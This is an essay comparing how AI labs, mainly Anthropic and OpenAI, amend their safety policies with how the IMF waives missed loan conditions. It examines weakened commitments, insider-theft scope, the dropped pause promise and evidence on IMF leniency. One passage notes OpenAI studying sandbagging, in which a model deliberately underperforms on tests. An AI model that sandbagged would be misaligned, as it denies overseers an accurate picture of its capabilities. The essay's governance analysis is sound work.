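Anthropic dropped its promise to pause nine months before its slowdown in November 2026, so the slowdown was voluntary. It dropped the promise by amending its policy, and an amendment can leave less of a record than a waiver. When the IMF's Board waives a criterion, anyone can still look up the target, the miss and the reason given. A lab that changes a requirement before missing it has no miss to report and can truthfully say it has always complied with its policy. A count of broken promises would therefore leave out some of the most important cases.

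### Four shortfalls in the first year

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced the tasks the policy named for testing autonomy, although the policy arguably required an amendment first. Some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. In one domain, the tests lacked the safety buffer the policy described.

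Anthropic's first policy included a buffer meant to stop a model from becoming dangerous between tests. Staff had to test a model each time its "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as raw computing power, grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to give warning while the model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute short of real danger, so that training could safely continue in the meantime. Anthropic found that it could not predict abilities well enough to design such a buffer, and used rough forecasts instead.

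Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal in all four cases, which amounts to granting itself a waiver. It then concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance. The revised policy allowed six months between rounds of tests, no longer named the tests in advance, and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts. In these three cases, Anthropic moved the rule closer to what it was already doing. In the fourth, the missing techniques, it mainly changed its practice instead, by starting to track the gaps.

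Some of this was sensible, since a three-day delay hurts nobody and Anthropic had found that the short deadline led to rushed tests. The change to the buffer is more troubling, because a lab that can't tell how close a model is to danger has reason to want a larger margin. But the same revision added a threshold for AI research and new internal checks, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed failings that outsiders would probably never have noticed.

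Anthropic dropped another early promise more quietly. In 2023 it had committed to define the tests for its next safety level, ASL-4, before training any model that needed ASL-3. Its changelog records that it removed this commitment in version 2.1, in March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not arrive grouped in neat levels. The summary of that version on Anthropic's updates page does not mention the change. Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company still had not publicly defined ASL-4, and a spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was out of date. By then the policy named thresholds that would require ASL-4 protections, but it left most details of those protections to a future update.

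### Which insiders count?

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, including by people who work at Anthropic. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to guard against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic promised to guard only against "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The standard therefore no longer covered an insider who was sophisticated but not working for a state, or one who was working for a state but not sophisticated.

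The new version also counts insiders as sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. A disgruntled engineer with that access is therefore out of scope, even without unusual skill or foreign backing.

Anthropic activated the standard for Opus 4 eight days later. Critics objected that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. They also pointed out that outsiders could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered, because Anthropic had not explained which systems "process model weights".

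On its updates page, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". It argued in the changelog that the danger at its first weapons threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to that than theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model. This is a reasonable argument about likelihood, but a single theft could be enough, because the thief could post the weights online and give everyone an unguarded model. The argument was just as strong in March, when Anthropic published the stricter wording, and Anthropic cited no new evidence in the changelog.

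Nothing public shows that Anthropic would have failed to meet the March version. If it had, its policy allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and to share the plan with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That would have left a record of the shortfall and the remedy, much as an IMF waiver does, but narrowing the standard made such a record unnecessary.

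### The end of the promise to pause

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic described protocols that it was "unilaterally adopting" and called the pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". As late as version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

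Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed that commitment and turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and might lower them if competitors were careless, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic left the safeguards already in place unchanged.

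In return, Anthropic took on more reporting duties. Before the rewrite, it had promised to publish summaries of its assessments when it released a model. It expected to share results on unreleased models with the government instead. Its Risk Reports now also cover some internal models, and under version 3.0, staff who had mostly seen only summaries received the full text. Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals it grades itself against. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them merely because it has failed to reach them.

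Anthropic attributed the rewrite partly to ambiguous test results and partly to politics, since governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It also argued that one company might be unable to achieve the higher safeguards alone, and cited as an example RAND's view that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible". The example somewhat favors Anthropic's argument, because GovAI equates the old policy's next security standard with SL4, one level lower, although Anthropic had expected to need something stronger than that eventually. Anthropic also considered defining the higher standards loosely enough to meet easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

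Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, led the rewrite. GovAI recounts his argument that the old policy gave everyone involved a reason not to find that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that finding could force Anthropic to stop work. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky also thinks that companies know too little about the future to choose binding commitments well. A company might bind itself to something burdensome that does little for safety.

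The point about incentives is probably right, but it applies to any condition with a serious consequence. A government has the same reason to misreport its deficit when a payment depends on it, and the IMF does not respond by making the payment unconditional. Having someone else measure would also reduce the temptation to misreport, while keeping the consequence.

GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first and then warmed to it. They thought Anthropic had three choices if it could not meet its own standard: pause and fall behind; keep the promise but use an exception, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding; or drop the promise openly. They thought the last was best. They still worried that the change made a dangerous release more likely and that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. They also thought Anthropic could have committed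 to more with little downside, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

### Had Anthropic reserved the right to change its mind?

Many people had read the promise as unconditional, often because Anthropic's staff had encouraged them to. According to thezvi, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it could not back out later. When someone complained that the policy left the conditions for a pause unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and quoted the commitment. Hubinger later explained that he had been describing where the lines were, not saying that Anthropic could never move them.

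The written policies support each side in part. Anthropic allowed for amendments from the beginning, with the Board's approval. But in the first policy it said it expected mostly "incremental" updates, such as a new safety level or slightly different tests. It expected a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. In a footnote about measuring risk, Anthropic also rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models could make dangerous models of its own acceptable.

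The exception grew much wider in October 2024. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* drew attention to the new clause on policy changes and its footnote. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

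In 2026, however, Anthropic used its general power to amend the policy instead of this exception, so it did not have to show that a particular rival had behaved recklessly. Thezvi also notes that the old exception applied when somebody else reached a dangerous threshold first, whereas the new policy allows Anthropic to be the first to cross one.

Some Anthropic staff conceded part of the criticism. Drake Thomas thought the new policy was better, but wrote that the first version and many employees' statements about it had made the commitments look "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. Thomas called this poor judgement. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that the change was "any kind of U-turn". That is hard to reconcile with removing what Anthropic had called the policy's most notable feature.

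Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking a promise. This seems fair, because if a company can drop a promise without embarrassment whenever it becomes inconvenient, nobody has a reason to rely on its next one. Thezvi suggests that Anthropic should now say it is "intending" to do things, rather than committed to them.

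### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was Medium or lower. The April 2025 revision dropped the Low and Medium levels and allowed OpenAI to release a model rated High if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The two rules are fairly similar in practice, since OpenAI judges under both whether its safeguards are sufficient. But the older framework at least described what Medium meant in each area, so readers could compare the result with that description.

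OpenAI also added its competitor clause and stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic danger, leaving it to ordinary usage rules. OpenAI had never rated a model above Medium for persuasion, so removing the category lifted no restrictions on any model. At the same time, it listed new dangers to study, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests.

The timing of OpenAI's framework revision was convenient for the company. In February 2025, it had warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It published the revision on 15 April, one day before releasing o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under the new version. It rated neither model High, but gave ChatGPT Agent that rating three months later.

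### Signs of learning and signs of escape

Labs learn things that justify changing their policies, so an amendment is not suspicious in itself. Four signs help show whether a lab changed a policy because it learned something or because it wanted to avoid a burden.

Two of the signs, timing and direction, follow from time inconsistency, since a lab avoiding a burden will mostly loosen its rules just before a model triggers them. Advance notice gives outsiders a chance to object before the change takes effect. Finally, a lab with nothing to hide can keep reporting how it would have done under the old standard, at least for a while. This last sign is probably the most useful, because it takes an honest lab little effort and restores the record that an amendment would otherwise erase.

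| Amendment | Timing | Direction | Notice | Reporting against the old standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After the misses, seven months before ASL-3 applied | Looser on testing, stricter on AI research and internal checks | Published on the day, with an account of the failings | Once, for the past year |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Eight days before the standard applied | Looser | Published on the day, as "minor" | None apparent |
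| Anthropic, February 2026 | Less than nine months before the research threshold | Looser on safeguards, stricter on reporting | Published on the day, with a long explanation | Partly, through the industry recommendations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One day before a release, three months before the first High rating | Mixed | Published shortly before the release, with an explanation | None apparent |

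None of the four seems to have come with much public notice. Anthropic's staff had seen drafts similar to version 3.0 for at least three months, according to Thomas, but the public got the final text on the day it took effect. Anthropic used to promise to publish changes before they took effect, but version 3.0 lets it publish them on the same day.

Anthropic's October 2024 revision looks most like learning, because the company described what had gone wrong and no model was about to trigger stronger safeguards. Its May 2025 change looks most like an escape from a commitment, although a fairly small one. It came at the last moment, loosened the standard without tightening anything else, and left outsiders unable to tell whether Anthropic would have met the earlier wording. OpenAI's revision falls between the two. Its timing was poor, but it is hard to name a model that OpenAI could release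 only because of the change.

The February 2026 rewrite is harder to judge because it was both candid and very convenient. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Acting early gave critics time to respond and was more honest than waiting until a model was ready. But a lab that sees a threshold coming can change its policy months ahead to avoid it, so acting early is weaker evidence of good faith than it first appears. Anthropic does better on the last sign than any of the others, since its Risk Reports are supposed to discuss the gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends to the industry, although it can also revise those recommendations and expects to.

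The rewrite may have spared Anthropic a demanding security requirement. The new research threshold started out with the same basic test as the highest research threshold in the old policy, which was two years of progress in one. Under version 2.2, a forecast of such progress was enough to cross the old threshold, and Anthropic would then have needed, at a minimum, security that could stop state-backed thieves. In November 2026, Anthropic declared the new threshold met, largely on the basis of a forecast, and was free to continue without that security. The two tests had diverged by then. The old one required roughly a thousandfold rise in effective compute within a year, so the same forecast might not have met it. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing a comparison of its forecast with the old threshold, but it does not appear to have done so.

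## How do IMF waivers work, and how often are they granted?

Governments' missed performance criteria are better documented than AI labs' amendments to their requirements, and IMF staff have figures on waivers going back to 1974. These figures are easy to misread because the government and the staff have often negotiated for months and settled most of the important issues before a request reaches the Executive Board.

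### From a missed target to a Board decision

Negotiators try to prevent needless misses when they set the criteria. According to the IMF staff paper *The Modalities of Conditionality* (January 2002), they typically set numerical targets with some margin around the forecast. They often add an adjuster, which changes the target automatically if, for example, foreign financing falls short. A government can therefore do somewhat worse than forecast and still meet its target.

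After the test date, the government reports its figures. If it has missed a criterion, a standard clause in the arrangement stops further payments until the government has consulted the IMF and they have agreed how payments can resume. IMF staff then have to work out why the government missed the criterion. If it borrowed too much from its banks because it didn't make the spending cuts it had agreed to, staff might ask for new measures. If the economy did worse than expected, or staff misjudged how much tax it would yield, they might simply adjust the target.

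The government puts its request and any further promises in a new letter of intent. Staff write a report with a recommendation, and the Board decides. If the government and staff can't agree on a remedy, the Board normally has no request to consider.

The type of loan also affects whether a government needs a waiver. Under the IMF's ordinary loans (stand-by and extended arrangements), only the most recent numerical criteria count. A government that missed its June target but met the December one can collect both payments without a waiver. Under the cheaper loans for low-income countries, each payment has its own criteria, so the Board must waive every miss. Some criteria, such as a ban on new external arrears, apply continuously. A government that breaches one of these needs a waiver even if it quickly reverses the breach.

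The IMF also uses the word "waiver" for two other decisions. The Board can waive the applicability of a criterion if a review is running so late that a new test date has passed but the figures for it aren't available yet. The Board can also waive the expectation that a country will repay early if it has drawn money on the basis of wrong figures. Sri Lanka's waivers for misreported arrears were probably of this second kind. The rates below cover only waivers for missed criteria, except that the figures for 1974 and 1990 also count modifications.

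### Sri Lanka's request in 2026

Sri Lanka later needed a waiver under its 48-month extended arrangement, worth about US$3 billion, although the programme was otherwise going fairly well. On 9 April 2026, its government and IMF staff agreed on the fifth and sixth reviews, which the Board would consider together.

Sri Lanka completed its prior actions, restoring electricity and fuel prices that covered costs, according to Hiru News. It had also met all the numerical criteria for the end of December 2025 and carried out most of the 22 structural benchmarks due by the end of February, some of them late. But it had run up new external payment arrears, which breached a continuous criterion. The Morning Telegraph reported that it had also not fully met a condition against imposing or tightening import restrictions.

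The title of the IMF's staff report, *Sri Lanka* (2026), includes a request for a waiver of one criterion, so the second lapse may not have needed a waiver. On 27 May, the IMF (2026) announced that the Board had completed both reviews. Sri Lanka received about US$695 million.

Hiru News called the result a pass "by the conventional measure", while The Morning Telegraph emphasised that the IMF had paid "despite two missed conditions". Both descriptions are accurate, but it is harder to tell whether the Board was lenient. Daily FT's *IMF says Board to consider SL review within weeks* reported that a cyclone and the war in the Middle East had hit the economy, which would justify some patience. But the prior actions concerned energy prices, so they are not evidence that Sri Lanka had dealt with its arrears.

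The same title also includes a request to modify performance criteria, as does the title of the IMF's *Ecuador* (2026), from another review that year. IMF staff explained in 1981 that a waiver suited a minor miss that had already happened, while a modification suited a miss that was expected because the programme's assumptions had failed.

### How the test for a waiver developed

The IMF introduced performance criteria in the 1950s. The Board approved its first explicit guidelines in 1968, which limited the use of performance clauses, and replaced them in 1979. The 1979 guidelines confined criteria to macroeconomic variables in all but exceptional cases. They also allowed the Managing Director to recommend a loan only if he judged that the government would carry out the programme.

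The test for granting a waiver came from staff papers and from the standard clause that stops payments; the IMF's 1979 guidelines contained none. In 1981, staff wrote that waivers were appropriate for minor, temporary or reversible deviations that "did not represent departures from agreed policies". If a government had strayed very far from its original intentions, staff generally preferred a new programme with new targets to rescuing the old one.

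The Board was much looser in practice. In January 2002, staff preliminarily estimated that 80 to 85 percent of waivers over the previous decade were not due to minor or technical problems or outside events. They inferred that most had followed policy slippages, in which the government had not done what it agreed to do. Few of these cases would have qualified under the 1981 description. Many governments may have corrected their course afterwards, but the estimate did not cover how often they did so or merely promised to.

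In May 2002 the IMF admitted that its guidance on waivers and its limits on structural conditions and prior actions had lost much of their force. Staff proposed to keep most of the substance of the 1979 guidelines but define the terms more tightly. Under their draft, the Board could grant a waiver if it expected the programme to meet its objectives and the programme was either substantially on track or likely to get back on track through corrective measures. The draft ruled out waivers for "major uncorrected policy slippages".

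The draft would have allowed corrections to count even if the Board only expected them. The guidelines adopted that September refer instead to corrective actions that the authorities have taken, and the IMF's current factsheet refers to actions they "are taking". These differences can matter a great deal, because a government that has only promised to raise a tax has not yet faced the political consequences and can still change its mind.

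The Board also has to be satisfied that the programme will succeed. Staff who helped design the programme supply most of the analysis behind this forecast. The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019), which covers programmes from September 2011 to the end of 2017, found that their growth assumptions were often too optimistic. This finding is about programme design, not waiver decisions, but staff who overestimate growth when they design a programme may well overestimate its chances of recovery too.

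Staff recognised in 2002 that no waiver policy could avoid all mistakes, since a generous Board will sometimes keep funding a programme that has gone wrong and a strict one will sometimes abandon a programme that would have succeeded. They also discussed the concern that easy waivers encourage unrealistic programmes, because governments are less likely to resist targets they can't meet. Kydland and Prescott's argument would predict something similar. Staff found the evidence inconclusive, though they could not rule out that the Board had sometimes used waivers for more than adapting sound programmes to new circumstances.

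### How often the Board grants waivers

How often waivers are granted depends heavily on what is counted. The table gives figures from the January 2002 paper and from the IMF's *Review of the 2002 Conditionality Guidelines* (2005). Structural performance criteria were reforms that a government had to complete by a set date, and the IMF stopped using them in 2009.

| Published | Period | What staff counted | As a share of | Result |
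|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1974 and 1990 | Arrangements with a waiver or modification | All stand-by and extended arrangements | About 23 percent in 1974, about 70 percent in 1990 |
| 2002 | 1990s | Waivers of numerical criteria | All numerical criteria | Roughly 5 percent overall, 10 percent in low-income programmes |
| 2002 | 1996–1999 | Waivers of structural criteria | All structural criteria | 25–30 percent |
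| 2005 | To 2003 | Waivers of numerical criteria | All numerical criteria | 10–20 percent |
| 2005 | To 2003 | Waivers of structural criteria | All structural criteria | 40–50 percent |

The share of tests that end in a waiver can be 5 percent even when 70 percent of programmes receive at least one. Suppose a programme has eight numerical criteria, each tested four times, and each of the 32 tests has an independent 5 percent chance of ending in a waiver. The chance that the programme receives at least one waiver is then 1 − 0.95³², or about 81 percent. The real figure would be lower, because a government that misses one target often misses several. Longer programmes with more criteria will also produce more waivers even if nobody's behaviour changes. Staff thought this explained much of the rise in waivers between 1974 and 1990.

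The 2005 figures are well above the 2002 figures even for years that both cover, so staff probably calculated them differently, and the jump from one series to the other is not evidence that waivers suddenly doubled. Both series also leave out criteria that a government missed before its programme collapsed, because the Board never granted waivers for them. The share of criteria missed must therefore be higher than the share waived.

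Both reviews found much higher waiver rates for structural criteria than for numerical ones. A numerical target usually has a margin, but a structural criterion had a deadline, and a government that passed a banking law one day late needed a waiver. Parliaments are also hard to predict. Another possible explanation is that staff included reforms that were desirable but not essential, perhaps to make a programme look stronger to the Board or to investors. The January 2002 paper offers some support for this, since the Board waived a larger share of the structural criteria outside the IMF's main areas of expertise, although there were few such criteria.

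Ten countries received more than a third of the waivers granted under ordinary loans between 1994 and 2000. Staff did not adjust this figure for how long each country had been borrowing, so it doesn't show that the Board favoured them. A high waiver rate did not always mean that a programme would fail. The Board waived 60 percent of Bulgaria's structural criteria and 25 percent of South Korea's, and both programmes succeeded after shaky starts. South Korea eventually carried out every reform for which it had received a waiver.

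The 2005 review found that delays like South Korea's were the most common reason for waivers of structural criteria. Staff increasingly turned the missed reform into a prior action, so the government had to complete it before the Board would grant the waiver. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.3-Codex first and left known jailbreaks to be fixed later.

The IMF also estimated the share of structural criteria that it waived and governments never carried out at all, excluding programmes that later collapsed. In ordinary loans, this share fell from 31 percent in 1995–97 to 17 percent in 2001–03. This is some of the best evidence that the Board used waivers to allow flexibility, because a Board that only wanted to keep lending would have had little reason to insist on the reforms.

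But completing a prior action is weak evidence that a government will keep its other promises. In the January 2002 paper, staff found that programmes with more prior actions were no more or less likely to stop, after accounting for the country's record in its previous programme. By 2005, updated research suggested that countries with many prior actions did worse than average on their later conditions. Staff warned that governments can meet prior actions in a "hit and run" way.

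Borrowers seem to have noticed that criteria were negotiable. In a 2003 survey, 83 percent of national authorities agreed that the IMF's waiver policy was flexible in taking corrective measures into account. But 40 percent disagreed that the timetables for structural reforms were realistic, which suggests that staff often pressed for dates that governments accepted reluctantly. Romania's programme named "prior actions" for future reviews well in advance, which the IMF's guidance forbade. Staff suspected that negotiators wanted a condition that looked harder to waive because so many criteria had been waived.

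### Requests that never reach the Board

Neither review reports how often the Board refuses waivers. Outright refusals are probably rare, since the staff normally support the requests that reach the Board. A low refusal rate alone can't show that the Board approves whatever it receives.

In a hypothetical case, 100 governments each miss a criterion. Sixty quickly agree on a remedy, 25 agree only after payments have stopped for six months, and 15 never agree. The Board receives 85 requests and approves them all, so its refusal rate is zero, yet 40 governments have gone without payments for at least six months. A prudent lender, as described earlier, would refuse some waivers in unclear cases. This lender has in effect done so, but its staff refused them before the Board met.

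A lender whose staff supported every request would also have a refusal rate of zero. To tell whether IMF staff do this, we have to look at how often programmes stop and how long reviews take. The 2005 review counted an interruption as permanent if the programme went off track and did not recover before the arrangement expired, and as temporary if the programme stopped for at least six months.

Permanent interruptions became less common after 2000, especially in ordinary loans. The figures for low-income countries were less reliable, because only seven of the newer arrangements had expired. Temporary interruptions stayed about as common or increased, and the average review was still 80 to 100 days late. The IMF interpreted the decline in permanent interruptions as a sign that governments were more committed to their programmes. Greater willingness to rescue failing programmes would also have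 reduced permanent interruptions, but reviews would probably have become faster too, and they did not.

A late payment can hurt a government that is short of foreign currency, so these delays are a penalty even if the Board eventually grants the waiver. Some of the delays may have been unrelated to missed criteria, though, since elections or slow data can also hold up a review.

The 2018 review reported that completion rates had fallen and more programmes had gone off track, and the IMF's directors wanted the Board to scrutinise this closely. The decline suggests that the Board and staff did not excuse every failure, since doing so should have allowed more programmes to finish. However, staff attributed the decline partly to weaker commitment by governments as reforms became politically harder, so some governments may have abandoned their programmes before the IMF did. Staff still judged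 that three-quarters of programmes had achieved at least some success, and found that completing a programme was an important reason for it.

The next review examined 132 programmes approved between 2018 and 2024, according to slides for the IMF's *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025). The Board concluded the review on 14 September 2026. Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable* reports that the IMF blamed some countries' failure to recover on repeated shocks and on governments not carrying out reforms. Future programmes will have more realistic assumptions, more planning for shocks and a more systematic assessment at the end.

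Staff will also regularly compare programmes with their original targets. This could reveal shortfalls that a count of waivers misses, because a government that has received several waivers and modifications may meet all its current targets while falling far short of the programme the Board first approved.

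## Why are missed conditions forgiven?

Waiver counts show how often the IMF forgives a missed condition, but not why. It may forgive on merit, because outside events caused the miss or because the government has credibly corrected it. It may be favouring allies of its largest shareholders, above all the United States. Or it may be protecting itself, since a lender that cuts off a borrower loses business and may have to admit that it designed the loan badly.

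These explanations predict different patterns. A lender that forgives on merit should be most patient with governments that suffered shocks or changed course, regardless of their allies. If shareholder politics matters, the lender should treat two governments with the same economic record differently when only one has a powerful ally. A self-interested lender should be lenient with almost everyone, except perhaps where its shareholders are watching closely.

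### Economic results and suspended loans

A missed criterion normally stops payments automatically, so the IMF exercises most of its discretion later, when it decides whether to resume them and on what terms. Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, therefore measured how long suspensions lasted. The study followed 53 African countries month by month from 1990 to 2000 and estimated which country characteristics went with longer or shorter suspensions.

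Economic results helped to predict when a programme would be suspended but were little help in predicting how long the suspension would last. A sharp fall in central bank reserves made a suspension more likely, but countries that had lost more reserves did not wait noticeably longer for lending to resume. Inflation and domestic credit, which feature in many IMF programmes, predicted neither the suspension nor its length. Only short-term government debt clearly affected the length, and governments with more of it waited longer.

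This is evidence against the view that merit decides. But Stone had to infer the suspensions largely from payment records and fill gaps in the economic data statistically, and the analysis did not measure whether governments had carried out structural reforms. Poor data would make merit look less important than it was. Inflation and credit predicted IMF lending well in studies of other regions, so merit may have mattered less in Africa than elsewhere.

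Some signs suggest that the IMF adapted to what a government could deliver. With other factors held constant, far-right governments waited at least four months longer than far-left ones. Stone interprets this to mean that the IMF pushed harder where a government was already willing to reform.

Data on waivers give some further support to the view that missed conditions are forgiven on merit. In *Unimplementable by design*, Reinsberg, Kentikelenis and Stubbs (2018) compiled records of 668 programmes that the IMF approved between 1980 and 2009. Countries in civil war got no easier terms at the start but received more waivers later, as we would expect if the Board was responding to events. This was a simple comparison, though, and countries at war differ from others in many ways.

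*Unimplementable by design* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021), the published version of the same paper, describes an older case study of 36 programmes in low-income countries between 1986 and 1994. The study identified 51 interruptions and attributed 33 of them to policy slippages. But its author found that the slippages had causes of their own, including political upheaval, economic shocks and natural disasters. If a government overspends because of a drought, an analyst could record the result as either a slippage or a shock. The IMF staff's view that most waivers in the 1990s followed policy slippages may therefore understate how often governments had a decent excuse.

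### Friends in Washington and Paris

The IMF's large shareholders benefit in the long run if it enforces its conditions, but in a particular crisis they may care more about helping an ally. Stone tested this idea in *Lending Credibility*, using monthly data from the 1990s on 26 post-Communist countries. The IMF suspended lending for shorter periods to large countries and those that received a lot of American aid. The book also quotes officials who protested, "Well, Bulgaria is not Russia!"

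The African study is a harder test, because few African countries seemed important enough in the 1990s for anyone to intervene on their behalf. Stone still found large differences. The table gives the best estimates and what the data support with 95 percent confidence. The CFA franc zone is a currency union of mostly former French colonies, and France guarantees its currency.

| Tie to a large shareholder | Best estimate | With 95 percent confidence |
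|---|---|---|
| US aid, highest level compared with lowest | Suspension of under 6 months instead of almost 24 | At least 4.7 months shorter |
| Membership of the CFA franc zone | Almost 17 months shorter | At least 6 months shorter |
| Membership of the Commonwealth | About a year shorter | Between two weeks and two years shorter |
| Voting like France at the UN, most similar compared with least | Not stated | More than 7 months shorter |

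The estimated effect of American aid looks large because of Egypt, which received about $2 billion a year from the United States in the early 1990s, while the average country in the sample received $32 million. A more ordinary difference in aid, of one standard deviation, changed the length of a suspension by between less than a month and three and a half months.

Stone found no effect of aid from France, Britain or the other rich countries on how long suspensions lasted, and the size of a country's stake in the IMF made no difference either. If American aid shortened suspensions only by filling a hole in the budget and making it easier for the government to meet its targets again, French and British aid should have worked just as well. These results make American influence a more plausible explanation, although Washington may also have given more aid to governments that it had good reason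 to think would reform.

Stone argues that better policies don't explain why members of the CFA zone and the Commonwealth returned to good standing sooner, because they did not then stay in good standing any longer than other countries. That is fairly persuasive, but the CFA members also devalued their shared currency in 1994. A devaluation can make it easier to meet IMF targets, so this one might have helped several of them return at around the same time. The study controls for recent changes in the exchange rate, but it is hard to separate the effect of one shared event from the effect of membership.

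Politics can also work against a borrower. Pakistan lost access to IMF money after it tested a nuclear weapon, and regained it after agreeing to help the United States against the Taliban in 2001. Stone points out that Pakistan's economic management was poor throughout. If so, neither the punishment nor the forgiveness had much to do with the loan's conditions.

Later work supports this general picture. Stone, in *Controlling Institutions*, used archives and interviews to trace American influence on programmes in Mexico, Russia, Korea, Indonesia and Argentina. Steinwand and Stone (2007), in *The International Monetary Fund*, reviewed the recent quantitative studies and found substantial evidence that major shareholders influenced every stage, from a country's entry into a programme to enforcement. Stone wrote or co-wrote all of these works, so they do not independently confirm one another.

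### Easier terms at the start

A lender can also favour a government by setting easier terms before any condition has been missed. Unlike forgiveness, this gives the government fewer conditions to miss, and it doesn't appear in the record of waivers.

Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, looked for such favours in the programmes of 96 countries between 1992 and 2002. He sorted conditions into 19 categories, such as limits on credit or reforms of banks, and counted how many applied to a country at each test. The average was about six. Countries that received more American aid tended to have fewer, but only if they were at least as vulnerable to a financial crisis as the average country in an IMF programme. Among vulnerable countries with capable governments, one standard deviation more aid reduced the number of categories by a third.

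The link with vulnerability makes the result more convincing. Recipients of American aid got easier terms only when they badly needed money and had most reason to ask for a favour. If they got easier terms simply because they were better run, we would expect the same advantage in quiet times. Countries in little danger seemed to get slightly more conditions if they received American aid, though there were few such cases.

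The United States held only about 17 percent of the votes, so it could not have done this by outvoting the other members. Stone describes a less formal process. The Board almost always votes unanimously on loans that staff have already negotiated, and it cannot amend them. Directors from other countries take no part in the negotiations, but the American director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after their trips, and in the largest crises senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the details. Stone thinks other governments tolerate this, as long as Washington does not do it too often, because they want the United States to stay committed to the institution.

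Domestic politics also affected the terms. Democracies had fewer categories of conditions than authoritarian governments, and each extra party in a coalition reduced the number of categories by about 2 percent. Staff may have decided on the merits not to ask for reforms that a fragile government could not pass, or governments may have bargained successfully by pleading weakness. In a simple comparison, Reinsberg and colleagues found instead that democracies had more conditions, and also more waivers. They counted individual conditions rather than categories, and a single category can contain one condition or ten.

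Stone's measure also leaves out prior actions, the steps a borrower must take before a loan begins. If the IMF excused an ally from some later conditions but required more prior actions, the change in timing would look like a favour.

The strongest challenge to the political explanation concerns how researchers identify America's friends. Many use votes in the UN General Assembly. Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, point out that these votes reflect a country's general outlook but not how much that country matters to Washington. Between 1981 and 2017, distance from the United States in UN voting had almost no relationship with the size of IMF loans (a correlation of −0.07) or the weight of their conditions (−0.03).

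Raw correlations prove little, because other differences between countries can hide a real effect. But Copelovitch and Powers also replaced UN votes with two other measures, shared treaties and shared membership of international organisations. Some results then reversed, so that countries further from the United States were more likely to start a programme and had larger ones. Average closeness to five major shareholders often predicted outcomes as well as closeness to the United States alone. They concluded that evidence for American dominance is mixed at best.

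This weakens the studies that rely on UN votes more than Stone's. Stone's evidence for American influence was aid, and Stone found no significant effect of voting with the United States in either Africa or the 96-country sample. Copelovitch and Powers also studied which countries got programmes and on what terms, so their results do not show how the IMF treated governments that later missed their conditions.

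### Temporary seats on the Security Council

Aid, treaties and votes are imperfect measures of political ties because a great power's friends may differ from other countries in ways that affect their economies. Seats on the UN Security Council partly solve this problem. Ten of the council's fifteen members serve two-year terms. A seat makes a country briefly useful to the great powers, but the country doesn't usually become better or worse at managing its budget at the same time. Researchers can therefore compare the same country before, during and after its term. If lenders treat it better when it takes its seat and worse when it leaves, politics is the most likely reason.

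Work by Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland helped popularize this approach, and Copelovitch and Powers say it is now conventional wisdom that temporary members get more loans on better terms. Scholars still disagree about whether the great powers are explicitly buying votes. The United States does seem to value the seats, since it gives temporary members a disproportionate share of its aid, especially before critical votes.

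The evidence is much weaker for forgiveness. In the data on 668 programmes, countries that held a temporary seat when their programme began had about eight fewer conditions than others, a sizeable reduction given that programmes averaged more than 50 binding conditions. But Reinsberg and colleagues found that these countries got no better treatment once the programme was under way. They suggest that the countries' terms had probably ended by then, so they had lost their leverage. Or these countries may have needed less forgiveness because they had fewer conditions to miss.

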